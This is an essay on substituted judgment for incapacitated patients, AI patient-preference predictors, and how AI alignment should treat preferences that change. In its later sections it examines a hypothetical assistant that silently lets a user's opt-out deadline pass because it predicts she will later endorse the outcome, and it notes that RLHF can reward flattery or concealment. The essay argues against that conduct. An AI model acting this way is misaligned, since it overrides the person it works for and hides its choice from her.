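In April 1976, doctors found that Joseph Saikewicz had a form of leukemia that is always fatal. He was 67 and had lived in Massachusetts state institutions since 1923. He had a severe intellectual disability, with an estimated mental age of under three, and communicated by gestures and grunts. He had never been able to make decisions about his treatment.

Without treatment, he would probably die painlessly within weeks or months. Chemotherapy had a 30–40% chance of producing a remission, which would probably last between two and thirteen months. The treatment would make him much sicker at first. The drugs had to drip into a vein for twelve or twenty-four hours a day, for up to five days. Doctors expected to have to restrain him because he was strong and would not understand what the tubes were for.

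A probate judge ordered in May that Saikewicz should not have the chemotherapy. The state's highest court upheld the order by a majority in July. Saikewicz died of pneumonia in September, without pain. Justice Liacos (1977) later set out the court's reasons in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*.

The strongest evidence for treatment was that most people with leukemia who can choose accept chemotherapy. Liacos replied that most people know why they are suffering, and their hope makes the pain easier to bear. For a fair comparison, one would have to ask how many would accept if they knew only that something unfamiliar would hurt them, that strangers might tie them down for long periods, and that they could not understand the benefits.

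The court therefore asked what Saikewicz would have decided if he were competent and took his present and future incompetence into account. He would understand leukemia and remission, but would also know that the real Saikewicz would understand neither. The court concluded that this competent Saikewicz would refuse treatment.

It is hard to say whose values this imagined man has. In a New Jersey case that the court discussed, Karen Quinlan's father could draw on years of living with his daughter before she lost consciousness, but Saikewicz had never compared a longer life with a more comfortable one. We could imagine a competent version of him who feared being restrained more than anything else, or one whose religion taught him to accept any treatment that might prolong life. Nothing in his 67 years makes either version more plausible. The court's opinion quotes a law professor's warning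 that substituted judgment does not permit attributing to someone "preferences he never had".

The judges did have evidence that chemotherapy would take him out of familiar surroundings and cause him pain and fear that nobody could explain to him. These are good reasons not to treat him, but a judge could have relied on all of them under a best-interests test. The guardian who investigated the case had in fact recommended against treatment on that basis.

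Massachusetts courts nevertheless keep the two tests separate. According to *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), a judge there may not authorise a proposed treatment merely because it is in the person's best interests. Liacos also said that if the judge is not persuaded that the patient would have refused life-prolonging treatment, the patient should get it. This is a sensible precaution, since a patient who has died cannot be treated later, but it doesn't establish what the patient would have wanted.

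### When "would have" has no answer

Saikewicz's case is extreme, but Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the rule is "indeterminate in content" for patients in general. A surrogate has to imagine the patient as competent, but the rule doesn't specify how competent she is, what mood she is in, what she believes or who is with her. The surrogate could imagine her as she was when she was last competent, at her most capable, or in her most typical state, and each of these could lead to a different decision.

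Another objection, which is easier to answer, is that if the patient were competent, she might not be ill and so would have no use for the treatment. Broström thinks a few clarifications can deal with this. For example, a surrogate can imagine that the patient wakes for an hour, understands her real condition and decides what should happen when she loses consciousness again. But someone still has to specify the details of that hour.

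Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher of 78, is unconscious with pneumonia. A month on a ventilator would be hard on her, but she would probably recover enough to go home, where she would need a lot of help. She never discussed ventilators with anyone. Suppose also that she would accept the ventilator if she woke for an hour with her daughter beside her, but refuse it if she woke alone with a doctor. Her daughter works shifts, so either could easily happen.

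Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, discuss attempts to clarify the rule with possible-worlds semantics, a theory of what makes "would have" statements true. On this theory, "if Ruth could decide, she would accept" describes imagined situations in which she can decide and everything else is as close to reality as possible. Some of the closest situations include Ruth's daughter and some do not, and none is closer than the others.

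The philosopher David Lewis held that a statement about what Ruth would have done is true only if she does it in *all* the closest situations. She accepts in some and refuses in others, so "she would have accepted" and "she would have refused" are both false. It is true, however, that she might have accepted and that she might have refused.

Robert Stalnaker thought that a "would have" statement concerns a single closest situation. When several are tied, we have to consider each way of breaking the tie. Ruth accepts in the situations with her daughter and refuses in those without her, so it is indeterminate whether she would have accepted or refused. But she does one or the other whichever situation we pick, so Stalnaker counts "either she would have accepted or she would have refused" as true, while Lewis counts it as false.

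| Statement about Ruth | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| She would have accepted the ventilator | false | indeterminate |
| She would have refused it | false | indeterminate |
| Either she would have accepted or she would have refused | false | true |
| She would have refused it if there were no chance of waking | true | true |

Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories leave Ruth's surrogate in much the same position. Neither decision is the one Ruth would have made on Lewis's theory, and no fact settles which one she would have made on Stalnaker's. Learning more about Ruth would not help, because her daughter could know exactly how both conversations would go and still have no answer.

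The last row of the table shows that a statement can be settled even when nobody has specified the details. Suppose that Ruth would refuse a ventilator if she had no chance of waking, whether she was alone or with her daughter, tired or rested, 60 or 78. Then, on both theories, she would have refused it. The gaps in the rule matter only when reasonable ways of filling them lead to different decisions. The experiments on unsettled preferences make it plausible that this sometimes happens, though they involved much less serious choices than Ruth's.

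People can also disagree about which ways of filling the gaps are reasonable. Broström suggests imagining the patient under favourable conditions, when she is well informed, has thought carefully and is not too strongly influenced by others. This would exclude a Ruth who refused because she had misunderstood the doctor. It is less clear that it would exclude the Ruth who woke alone. Loneliness may distort her judgement, but it may also remind her of something important, since she will spend many hours alone if she goes home. There may be several equally good ways of improving Ruth's judgement, as Velleman said of the fully informed adviser.

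Saikewicz's hypothetical refusal was settled only if he would have refused under every reasonable way of giving him adult values. A judge could call it settled by ruling out the religious version of him, but would need a reason to do so, and there was none in Saikewicz's life.

### Software that predicts preferences

Surrogates often misjudge what a patient wants, even when the patient has a settled view. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a review of the research that found they were wrong in about a third of cases. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model called the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, attitudes and so on, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. The model would then use the answers of people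 like an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would want.

Critics objected that this treats a patient as a typical member of a group. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a separate predictor for each patient. Engineers would take a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and train it further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and perhaps social media posts. Doctors and relatives could then question this "digital psychological twin" about the decision. Its answer might cite an email in which Ruth said she would hate to live as her brother did after his stroke.

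This kind of predictor is still mostly a plan. When Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026), they had not finished a prototype. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) noted that no clinic had adopted a preference predictor of any kind in the eighteen years since the first proposal.

However, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) tested related systems in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on facts likely to be in a health record, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. Each model predicted whether a participant would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. All three did better than the participants' own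 partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the best model was moderately better than chance.

Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports almost the same figure for GPT-4, a language model since far surpassed by newer ones. It predicted choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy in one experiment and 69.9% in another. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% after five sample choices to 64% after ten and then levelled off. The patients may not have been real, however, because *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which seems to describe the same project, tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients whose choices researchers had generated from real data about cancer care. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, also say that the earlier 70%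 came from data in which preferences were very similar, and that it remained unclear how well such models predict people whose preferences differ, which is the more important ability for Ruth's doctors.

Results outside medicine are mixed. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models built to imitate particular people predicted fewer than 60% of those people's choices. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind did better by simulating each of 1,052 people from a two-hour interview. Earp and colleagues cite this study's result of 85% and suggest that a predictor that did as well on medical questions would be much better than most human surrogates.

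However, the 85% is relative to people's own consistency. Participants changed some of their answers when they took the same survey again two weeks later, and the simulations matched the original answers about 85% as well as the participants' second answers did. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched 0.85 × 80%, or 68%. That would be close to the figure for human surrogates, although the questions were different.

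### What an accurate prediction matches

A program could predict one thing well and another badly, so its designers have to decide what the correct answer is before they can measure accuracy. Biller-Andorno (2021), in *Up close and personal*, describes facing this problem while planning a predictor for resuscitation decisions. Her group could have trained it to predict the instruction already in a patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted, or the one patient and doctor would have agreed on. It could also have predicted whether doctors would actually attempt resuscitation, or what would be best for the patient.

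The Swiss models predicted what people said in a survey while they were able to answer. Broström argues that such tests cannot show whether a surrogate has followed substituted judgment. A surrogate needs the opinion the patient would form in a real emergency, which may differ from the one the patient held, while healthy, about an imaginary emergency. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

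Researchers could instead wait for patients to recover and ask them. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* describes plans for such a test using data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. Ahmad, who leads the work, acknowledges that he can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can confirm it. This leaves out everyone who died, including any who might have preferred to die. Earp and colleagues accept that a survivor's answer may also differ from the one she would have given before treatment, so a program that predicted her answer correctly might have predicted only that she would later be glad she was treated.

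All these tests also assume that every patient has a preference to match. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients have a settled preference about resuscitation, while the other 30 are like Ruth and are equally likely to say yes or no, depending on the day. A program that had all the information about these patients except the day of the survey would match the first 70 and, by luck, about 15 of the other 30, for a total of only about 85.

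If the program matched 70.6%, as the best Swiss model did, about 15 of those points would come from patients who had no preference to predict. The other 55.6 would come from the 70 patients who did have one, an accuracy of 79% for that group. The overall score would therefore understate the program's accuracy for patients with preferences, while counting meaningless matches as successes for the rest. Nobody knows how many patients are like Ruth, so nobody can yet correct real scores this way.

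### A better guess than a relative's

Earp and colleagues reply to their critics by comparing the predictor with current practice. Doctors already make these decisions with little certainty, relatives often guess wrong and find the responsibility very stressful, and some patients have no relatives to ask. Since no method can show for certain what an incapacitated patient wanted, Earp and colleagues recommend finding the best available estimate. Doctors and relatives would still decide, using the prediction as one piece of evidence.

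This is a good answer for patients who have a settled preference. If a program predicts their choices more accurately than their relatives do, more of them will get the treatment they would have chosen. There is some doubt about whether it does, because researchers have mostly tested relatives, like programs, against survey answers. A daughter might be worse than a program at predicting what her mother would tick on a form but better at recognising what she would decide after a long conversation. Broström thinks the studies leave this possibility open.

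Comparing the program with her daughter does not help in Ruth's case, because there is no fact about what Ruth would have wanted, so neither can be right. Bioethicists who doubt substituted judgment do not always distinguish this from cases where the fact exists but we cannot discover it. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* discusses an article by Brudney on the "irreducible uncertainty" of many such decisions. If a patient would have wanted something but we cannot find out what, it still makes sense to prefer the guess that is more likely to be right, whereas if there is no fact to find out, no guess is more likely to be right than another.

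Earp and colleagues also say that a predictor should do more than forecast the patient's actual choice. If Ruth had refused an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles, they would want the predictor to set the fear aside and find the treatment that fits her deeper values. This deals with many of the ways a real choice can go wrong. But Ruth may care deeply about both staying alive for her daughter and not depending on anyone, and may never have decided which matters more.

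A predictor could still be useful if it identified patients who, like Ruth, may have no settled preference. Engineers could run the predictor on Ruth's decision many times, changing details such as who was in the room and how she had slept. If its predictions varied with these details, she might have no settled preference.

The answers of language models also change with the politeness or wording of a question, as several critics have complained, so a change in the prediction might come from the program and not from Ruth. Earp and colleagues hope to reduce this problem with techniques such as combining the answers to many versions of a question. That would remove noise when the patient has a definite preference, but it could also make an even split in Ruth's case look like a single clear answer. Some critics already worry that families will find it hard to resist an answer with a number attached.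 Ruth's doctors would need to see how the predictions varied, and whether the variation came from details that would have mattered to her.

If Ruth's doctors found that she had no settled preference, they would need to base the decision on something else, such as what would be best for her. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using predictors to improve decisions about what is best for a patient. The doctors could, for instance, give weight to how much Ruth enjoyed being at home, without claiming that she would have chosen the ventilator.

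Broström gives a different reason to keep asking what Ruth would have decided. He thinks substituted judgment is best understood as a way of showing respect, in which the surrogate tries to see the decision from the patient's point of view and does not treat her own as special. On this account, Ruth's daughter does her no moral harm merely by getting the answer wrong, if she has seriously tried to find it. The account works even if Ruth's preference was unsettled, but it makes a program's higher score a weaker reason to rely on the program instead of her daughter.

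## An AI that leaves a difficulty because it predicts gladness

Ruth cannot tell her doctors what she wants, so they have to predict it. Most people who use an AI assistant can say what they want, but the assistant might still act on a prediction of what they will think later. Suppose the national service default is in force and Joan, who is eighteen, has an assistant that handles her forms. She tells it that she does not want to spend a year in the barracks. It could return the opt-out form in her inbox within seconds, but it doesn't, because it predicts that she will be glad she served. Joan forgets the deadline, serves her year and comes home proud of it.

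Someone could defend the assistant like this:

1. The assistant could spare Joan the year by returning the form.
2. If it does not return the form, she will go, and afterwards she will endorse its decision.
3. This prediction is accurate.
4. So by not returning the form, the assistant respects what Joan wants.

The second step can fail, as it would have with Cowart, who was glad to be alive but never endorsed the decision to override him. In other cases it will be correct, and Joan may look back and judge that the assistant was right.

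The last step does not follow from the others, even if the assistant can perfectly predict what people will come to think, whichever way it acts. Such an assistant also knows that if it returns the form, Joan will spend the year at home and endorse that decision instead. By the same reasoning, returning the form respects what she wants. But she cannot prefer going to staying and also prefer staying to going. This is a worse fault than the third step's reliance on predictions that nobody can yet make, an objection that weakens as AI improves.

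The assistant predicts what Joan will want if it does nothing, but draws a conclusion about what she wants now. In May she wants to stay at home. Her cousin has no preference in May, so the assistant has no preference of his to respect. In both cases the assistant would correctly predict a preference that its own inaction helps to produce.

Joan might be glad of the year if she went through it and regret missing it if she were spared. She would then prefer the year from both later standpoints, and Howard's rule would support leaving the form alone. The assistant would have a good reason to argue with her in May, but it would still be overriding her if it said nothing and let the deadline pass.

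An assistant can sometimes leave a difficulty in place without relying on a prediction of gladness. Suppose a student asks for hints rather than answers because she wants to learn algebra. Late at night she begs for the answer, and the assistant gives her another hint. She will probably be glad later, but the assistant can point to an aim she already has. The hint serves that aim, like Harman's evening of work on her paper, and the student's later gladness would come from the same aim.

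### Judging by the preferences at the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a formal rule that resembles the defence of Joan's assistant. *Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with people's preferences, values or intentions. Most approaches treat those preferences as a fixed target, but Kanwal and Tran treat them as something that changes, partly because of the AI. In their notation, θ<sub>T</sub> stands for the preferences a person holds at the final time T, and τ stands for the whole course of events up to then, including what the AI does. The AI should try to improve the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy several constraints. One of these is *reflective endorsement*:

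D(τ; θ<sub>T</sub>) ≤ ε

Here D is the person's dissatisfaction with the course of events, judged by the preferences she holds at the end, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. D is high when she would then prefer some readily available alternative. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure D. A simple measure is the number of points by which she prefers the alternative, or zero if she does not prefer it.

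In the discussion of marriage, the Joan who endures the year values it at 70 and being spared at 30, so her dissatisfaction is zero. The Joan who is spared values being spared at 60 and the year at 10, so her dissatisfaction is also zero. Both leaving the form alone and returning it therefore pass the test, even if the designers tolerate no dissatisfaction.

The test does no better with Bykvist's marriage dilemma. If the woman marries, she will prefer single life by 0 − (−2) = 2 points. If she stays single, she will prefer marriage by 8 − 6 = 2 points. Because the two gaps are equal, both options pass or both fail, depending on ε, even though she would dislike being married (−2) and like being single (6).

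The constraint can still rule out some interventions. Cowart's preferences years later were against the treatment he had received, so it would probably have failed the constraint. The result also depends on when the person's preferences are assessed. Joan might be very dissatisfied in her second week and not at all two years later. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and suggest that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at a single time.

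Their other constraints might distinguish between Joan's options. Under *bounded influence*, an AI may not move a person's preferences too far from where they would have ended up under some baseline policy. If the baseline is an assistant that does nothing, Joan would go and end up with scores of 70 and 30. Returning the form would give her scores of 10 and 60, a distance of √(60² + 30²), or about 67, from the baseline. Helping her would therefore count as a large influence, and leaving the form alone would count as none.

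If the baseline is instead a human secretary who returns forms when asked, returning the form counts as having no influence, and leaving it alone moves Joan by 67. This second baseline seems fairer, since Joan has told the assistant what she wants. But choosing it depends on a view about what assistants owe the people they work for, and that view doesn't come from Joan's rankings. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on context, and in education might be a human tutor.

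Kanwal and Tran also propose that when a person's preferences are uncertain, unstable or in conflict, an AI should lean towards keeping her options open. This would favour returning the form if Joan could still volunteer next year, because she could never get back a year spent in the barracks. The rule is a sensible tie-breaker, but the AI would still not know what she wants. Kanwal and Tran admit that once designers model preferences as changing, "alignment becomes underdetermined without further normative commitments".

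### Eight rival objectives

That admission follows earlier work by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), whose *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* sets out the problem in a form that engineers could use. In the standard model of an AI that learns by trial and error, each action changes the state of the world and earns a reward set by one fixed function. The AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can then change the person as well as the world, and its reward can depend on which version of her judges it.

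They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best according to every version of the person that the AI could bring about. Their example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows them anyway, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more. Bob's first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. An AI that adds up his satisfaction at each moment and maximises the total will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is greater than zero.

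Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI might have in such situations. Three are easy to apply to Joan if we treat her scores for each life as her rewards.

| Preferences that count | Form left alone | Form returned |
|---|---|---|
| Those Joan has at the start | 20 | 40 |
| Those she has at the end | 70 | 60 |
| Those she has at each stage, with two equal stages | 20 + 70 = 90 | 40 + 60 = 100 |
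| Those she has at each stage, with the later stage three times as long | 20 + 210 = 230 | 40 + 180 = 220 |

The objective in the second row, which Carroll and colleagues call *final reward*, is close to the reasoning of Joan's assistant. It is appealing because people often judge best in retrospect, when they know more. But it gives no weight to what the person thought before, and Carroll and colleagues describe it as "carte blanche" for influence. In Bob's case, an AI with only one step left would still convert him, because the objective counts only the converted Bob's judgment.

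They think one standard way of training chatbots resembles this objective. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Because people judge an answer after reading it, training can reward a model for winning them over by flattery or hiding information.

The third and fourth rows differ only in how long Joan will live with her new preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about a simple model in which an AI can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. If the switch brings any lasting gain in average reward, an AI that plans far enough ahead will find that the gain outweighs any reward lost in making the switch. An eighteen-year-old has perhaps sixty years to be glad of an ordeal, so an assistant that counted all of them could justify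 a very bad year.

Serving a person's starting preferences can also harm them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained to serve the preferences he had at the outset. If he approved of unhealthy ways of thinking at that point, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They also borrow a case from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry does not make him happy. His assistant could push him into becoming one, and should do so according to his starting preferences. But once Derek lives as a poet he hates it, and the assistant would keep him there because it still serves his original preferences.

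The remaining objectives include judging by the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, and picking one version of the person as the authority. Each of the eight objectives either permits influence that seems wrong or makes the AI nearly useless. We also cannot tell from the mathematics which influence is wrong. The numbers in Bob's case could also describe a story in which the AI draws him into something worthwhile, and then the influence can seem welcome.

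Keswani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their work on kidney choices. They argue that an AI should follow legitimate changes of preference but might ignore illegitimate ones, and that developers can't distinguish the two without knowing how a change came about. Joan's scores of 70 and 30 don't provide that information, because they would be the same whether the barracks taught her something or wore her down.

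### When every version of the person must agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a unanimity rule, under which an AI may follow a policy only if every possible version of the person ranks it at least as high as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI should pick one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another.

This rule would stop the AI from converting Bob. Surprisingly, it would also stop the assistant from returning Joan's form. If the assistant does nothing, she goes. Returning the form is better by her scores before the year (40 against 20) and by those she would have after being spared (60 against 10), but the Joan who had endured the year would rank it lower (30 against 70). The rule lets that later Joan block the help, even though she will exist only if the assistant doesn't give it.

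Suppose instead that the law kept Joan at home unless someone enrolled her. Enrolling her would then fail the test, because she prefers staying. The rule selects inaction in both cases, and what counts as inaction depends on the ministry's choice of default. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule risks "privileging inaction", and say that where it permits only inaction, developers may need to ask whether to build the system at all. That caution suits a recommender system, which people could live without, but it is a poor fit for Joan's assistant, because she has given it a job and is relying on it.

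### An AI that holds people to their past

The opposite worry is that an assistant that always serves a person's existing preferences will stop her from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, studies this with a mathematical model. Each simulated person has values and an assistant that keeps a record of them. She also has a social environment that suits some values better than others and keeps drifting. The environment pulls her values towards it, while conversations with the assistant pull them back towards the record.

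In the long run the person trails behind the environment by a distance of

v(α + λ) / (λw),

where v is the speed of the drift, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its record, and w is how fast the person adapts. With the default settings for a slow drift (v = 0.002, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), someone whose assistant exerts no pull trails by 0.04. At the default pull of 0.1 the distance doubles to 0.08, and at 0.4 it reaches 0.2. A person's utility in the model falls as the distance grows, and Tomašev and colleagues prove that total error rises with every increase in α. They connect this to Paul's work, arguing that an assistant which anchors people to their present values may prevent the experiences through which they would grow.

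This result should not be used to defend Joan's assistant, because utility in the model measures fit with the surrounding society, not whether people are better off by their own preferences. A dissident in a cruel society would have low utility, yet Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting society can be a moral necessity. The pull α also comes from conversation, and assistants in the model carry out the tasks people give them whatever the value of α, so the theorem does not count against returning a form.

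The model does support updating the assistant's record of people as they change. If the assistant does this ten times faster, with λ = 1 and α = 0.1, the distance falls to 0.044, almost as low as with no pull. Joan's assistant could avoid holding her to her past by asking her again next spring.

### Meeting a future self

The assistant could instead show Joan its forecast and let her decide. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues tested something similar in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025). They recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 in the United States. Each participant described a decision they faced in the next year and were unsure about, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Most of the decisions concerned education, careers or moving house. Participants then uploaded a photograph and a voice recording.

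The researchers used these to build an avatar of each participant thirty years older, with an aged face, the participant's own voice and a language model to hold the conversation. One group met a self who had taken option A, another met a self who had taken option B, and a third met both. A fourth group also met a self who had taken an option C that the system had invented. The conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way. Everyone stated, both before and after, which option they favoured.

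Of the 38 people who met only their option-A self, seven moved to A, compared with three of the 37 in the control group (p = 0.068). Of the 39 who met only their option-B self, 15.4% moved to B (p = 0.054). The paper gives the control group's figure for this move as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another. Neither result reaches the usual threshold of 0.05, and each depends on a handful of people. The results were clearer for those who met more than one self. Of the 38 who met both, 34.2% switched between A and B, against 10.8% of the control group (p = 0.015). In the group that met three selves, 20% came to favour the invented option, while 2.7% of the control group favoured anything other than A or B (p = 0.019).

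Poonsiriwong and colleagues had the language model write a future in which each choice turned out well, so the avatars were not really forecasts. A happy doctor was no evidence that medicine would suit the participant better than engineering, because the participant would have met an equally contented self whichever option the researchers had assigned. Some participants may have changed their minds because the conversation raised considerations they had missed. Some of the switching may also come from spending longer on the question, since the control group had no minimum time to think. The study measured what people intended to do that day and did not follow up on what they did.

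Even so, the experiment suggests how showing someone a forecast could change the outcome. The forecast that Joan will be glad if she goes can be true whether or not she hears it, but telling her that she will go and be glad may make that true. If her choice is self-reinforcing, an assistant could show her either future, move her towards it and turn out to be right. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing several futures by default and describing them as simulations. This removes the push in one direction but still disturbs people's preferences, since those who met both selves changed their minds about three times as often as the control group.

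Hearing the forecast might also affect how glad people are later. For instance, a recruit who expects to be proud might look for things to be proud of. The experiment did not test this.

### Predicting a change of preference

For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected some of the data a real forecaster would need. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys in which they rated, from one to seven, 52 everyday preferences about things such as food, risk and work. In each survey, they also named something new they expected to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might change. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again.

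Li and colleagues counted an experience as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that measure, 17.5% of 470 experiences changed preferences, and the ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average. With a threshold of one point, the share was 69.6%.

These figures probably overstate how often the experiences themselves changed anyone. Ratings also change because of mood or carelessness, as the repeated kidney choices showed, and the main estimate leaves out people whose plans fell through, who could have served as a comparison. Nearly nine in ten participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they were not typical of the public. Participants also predicted their own future ratings. Li and colleagues released these predictions without reporting their accuracy, but note that the data could test for *projection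 bias*, the tendency to overestimate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones.

Li and colleagues used the survey to build a test for AI models. It has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. A life event may change a user's preference during that time, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. The model then chooses which of five replies suits the user now. Of the 25 models in the main test, the best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. On a sample of 200 questions, two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5%. They did no better when given only the relevant conversations, scoring 27% and 58%. When the researchers added one sentence to those conversations in which the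 user stated the change, the scores rose to 49% and 69%.

Li and colleagues made the questions hard by removing any that one of five models could answer without the conversations. The questions also concern changes that have already happened. Predicting what Joan will endorse after a year she has not begun is a different and probably harder task. The gain from a single sentence suggests that asking people what they want is often better than inferring it. Unlike the programs that predict the choices of unconscious patients, Joan's assistant can ask.

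Like the tests of those programs, this one assumes there is a preference to find, because every simulated user has one current value for each preference. A model could therefore score 100% and still give a confident answer for Joan's cousin even if the cousin has no such preference.

### What AI companies publish

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training, and according to the preface, "its content directly shapes Claude's behavior", so its wording can affect a great many people. If a company told its models to do whatever users would endorse on reflection, the instruction would not settle Joan's case unless it also specified which Joan does the reflecting.

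OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI wrote, when introducing an earlier version, that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. This emphasizes the decision a person makes now over what she will think of it later. An assistant that quietly let Joan's deadline pass because it expected the year to improve her would seem to have an agenda, even if it meant well.

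*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because doing so would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same concern applies to judgements about which hardships are good for people. OpenAI also commits to optimising its models' responses for users' benefit rather than revenue. That rules out some bad motives, but when the options would produce different people, "benefit" is as ambiguous as "better off" was in the ministry's test.

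### Four policies

Since no objective seems right in every case, developers may have to settle for acceptable policies. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat hopeful about this, because people manage to help each other fairly well without a theory of changing selves.

The simplest policy is to follow the present request. Joan has asked to stay at home, so the assistant returns the form. She makes the decision and can correct the assistant if it misunderstands her. This policy also differs from serving her starting preferences forever. An assistant that follows requests would let Derek stop being a poet the day he asked to, whereas one that maximised his original ambition would keep pushing him back. The policy does not protect people from requests they will regret, and it offers nothing to the cousin, who has made no request. If the assistant asks him, his answer may depend on how it words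 the question.

Another policy is to ask for consent in advance. Someone who does want to get through the year could tell her assistant in January to ignore any plea to be brought home during the first month. The assistant would then have her instruction to leave her in difficulty, and a prediction that she will approve is no substitute for that. But she may change her mind. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. It is unclear which request has authority, even though Alice knows what a burger tastes like. Someone who consents to an ordeal does not know what she is agreeing to. Advance consent is therefore most convincing when it covers a specific hardship and a short period (Cowart thought a single day was long enough for pain like his), and when the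 person has agreed on a way out.

An assistant can also proceed by reversible steps, as Ullmann-Margalit recommended for big decisions. It could return Joan's form, tell her that volunteers can spend a weekend at the barracks in August, and ask her again afterwards. This works well when the first step can be undone, but small steps can add up to a large change. Suppose Joan's score for the year rose by five points a month for ten months, from 20 to 70. A limit on how fast an assistant may change someone would allow each month's change, and therefore the full 50 points. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the total as well as the speed, which would require the assistant to have a record of where she started.

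The strictest policy is to withhold help only if the person would agree from every standpoint. This reverses Carroll and colleagues' rule, which requires unanimity before the assistant removes a hardship. A man learning to walk again after an accident may hate his exercises, but he wants to walk, he will be glad of the exercises if he does them, and he will be sorry if an assistant keeps arranging a wheelchair to spare him the effort. He favours the exercises from all three standpoints, so the assistant may refuse to arrange the wheelchair for a trip across the room. Joan would object both before the year and after being spared it, so the assistant has to return the form.

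This policy is stricter than Howard's rule, which depends only on the two later standpoints. It blocks the argument about predicted endorsement because the approval of the self who endured is never enough by itself. It would also have stopped Cowart's doctors, who lacked his agreement both before and after treatment. But it assumes that helping is right when the standpoints disagree, and that assumption needs a defence.

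### Helping changes people too

The strongest reply on behalf of Joan's assistant is that returning the form would shape her too. If the assistant spares her the year, she will become someone who is glad of her comfort and thanks the assistant for it. An assistant that removes every hardship also produces people who approve of what it did. If approval that an assistant has produced cannot justify leaving a hardship in place, it cannot justify removing one either.

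Some evidence suggests that help changes what people want. In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the same purpose. The researchers measured that choice right after one short conversation, so the effect may not last. But a lonely student who turned to an assistant every evening for a year might well come to prefer it to the effort of making friends, and be content with that.

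The reply is correct as far as it goes. An indeterminate preference does not favour help, so the strictest policy does not follow from it. If Joan's cousin has no preference about the year, neither returning his form nor leaving it alone respects what he wants. But the reply also weakens the original argument, because it removes the claim that the assistant was doing what the person wanted. The assistant then needs some other reason to let a hardship go ahead.

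Joan's request is a reason in the other direction, because it concerns her own life and the assistant's job is to act for her. The request does not prove that her preferences in May are wiser than the ones she would have had the following summer. But her later self cannot give instructions in May, and if the assistant disagrees with her request, it can tell her while she still has time to answer. Leaving the form unreturned without telling her denies her that chance. An assistant that had said "I think you would be glad you went, and I will return the form on Friday unless you change your mind" would have used the same prediction without deciding for her.

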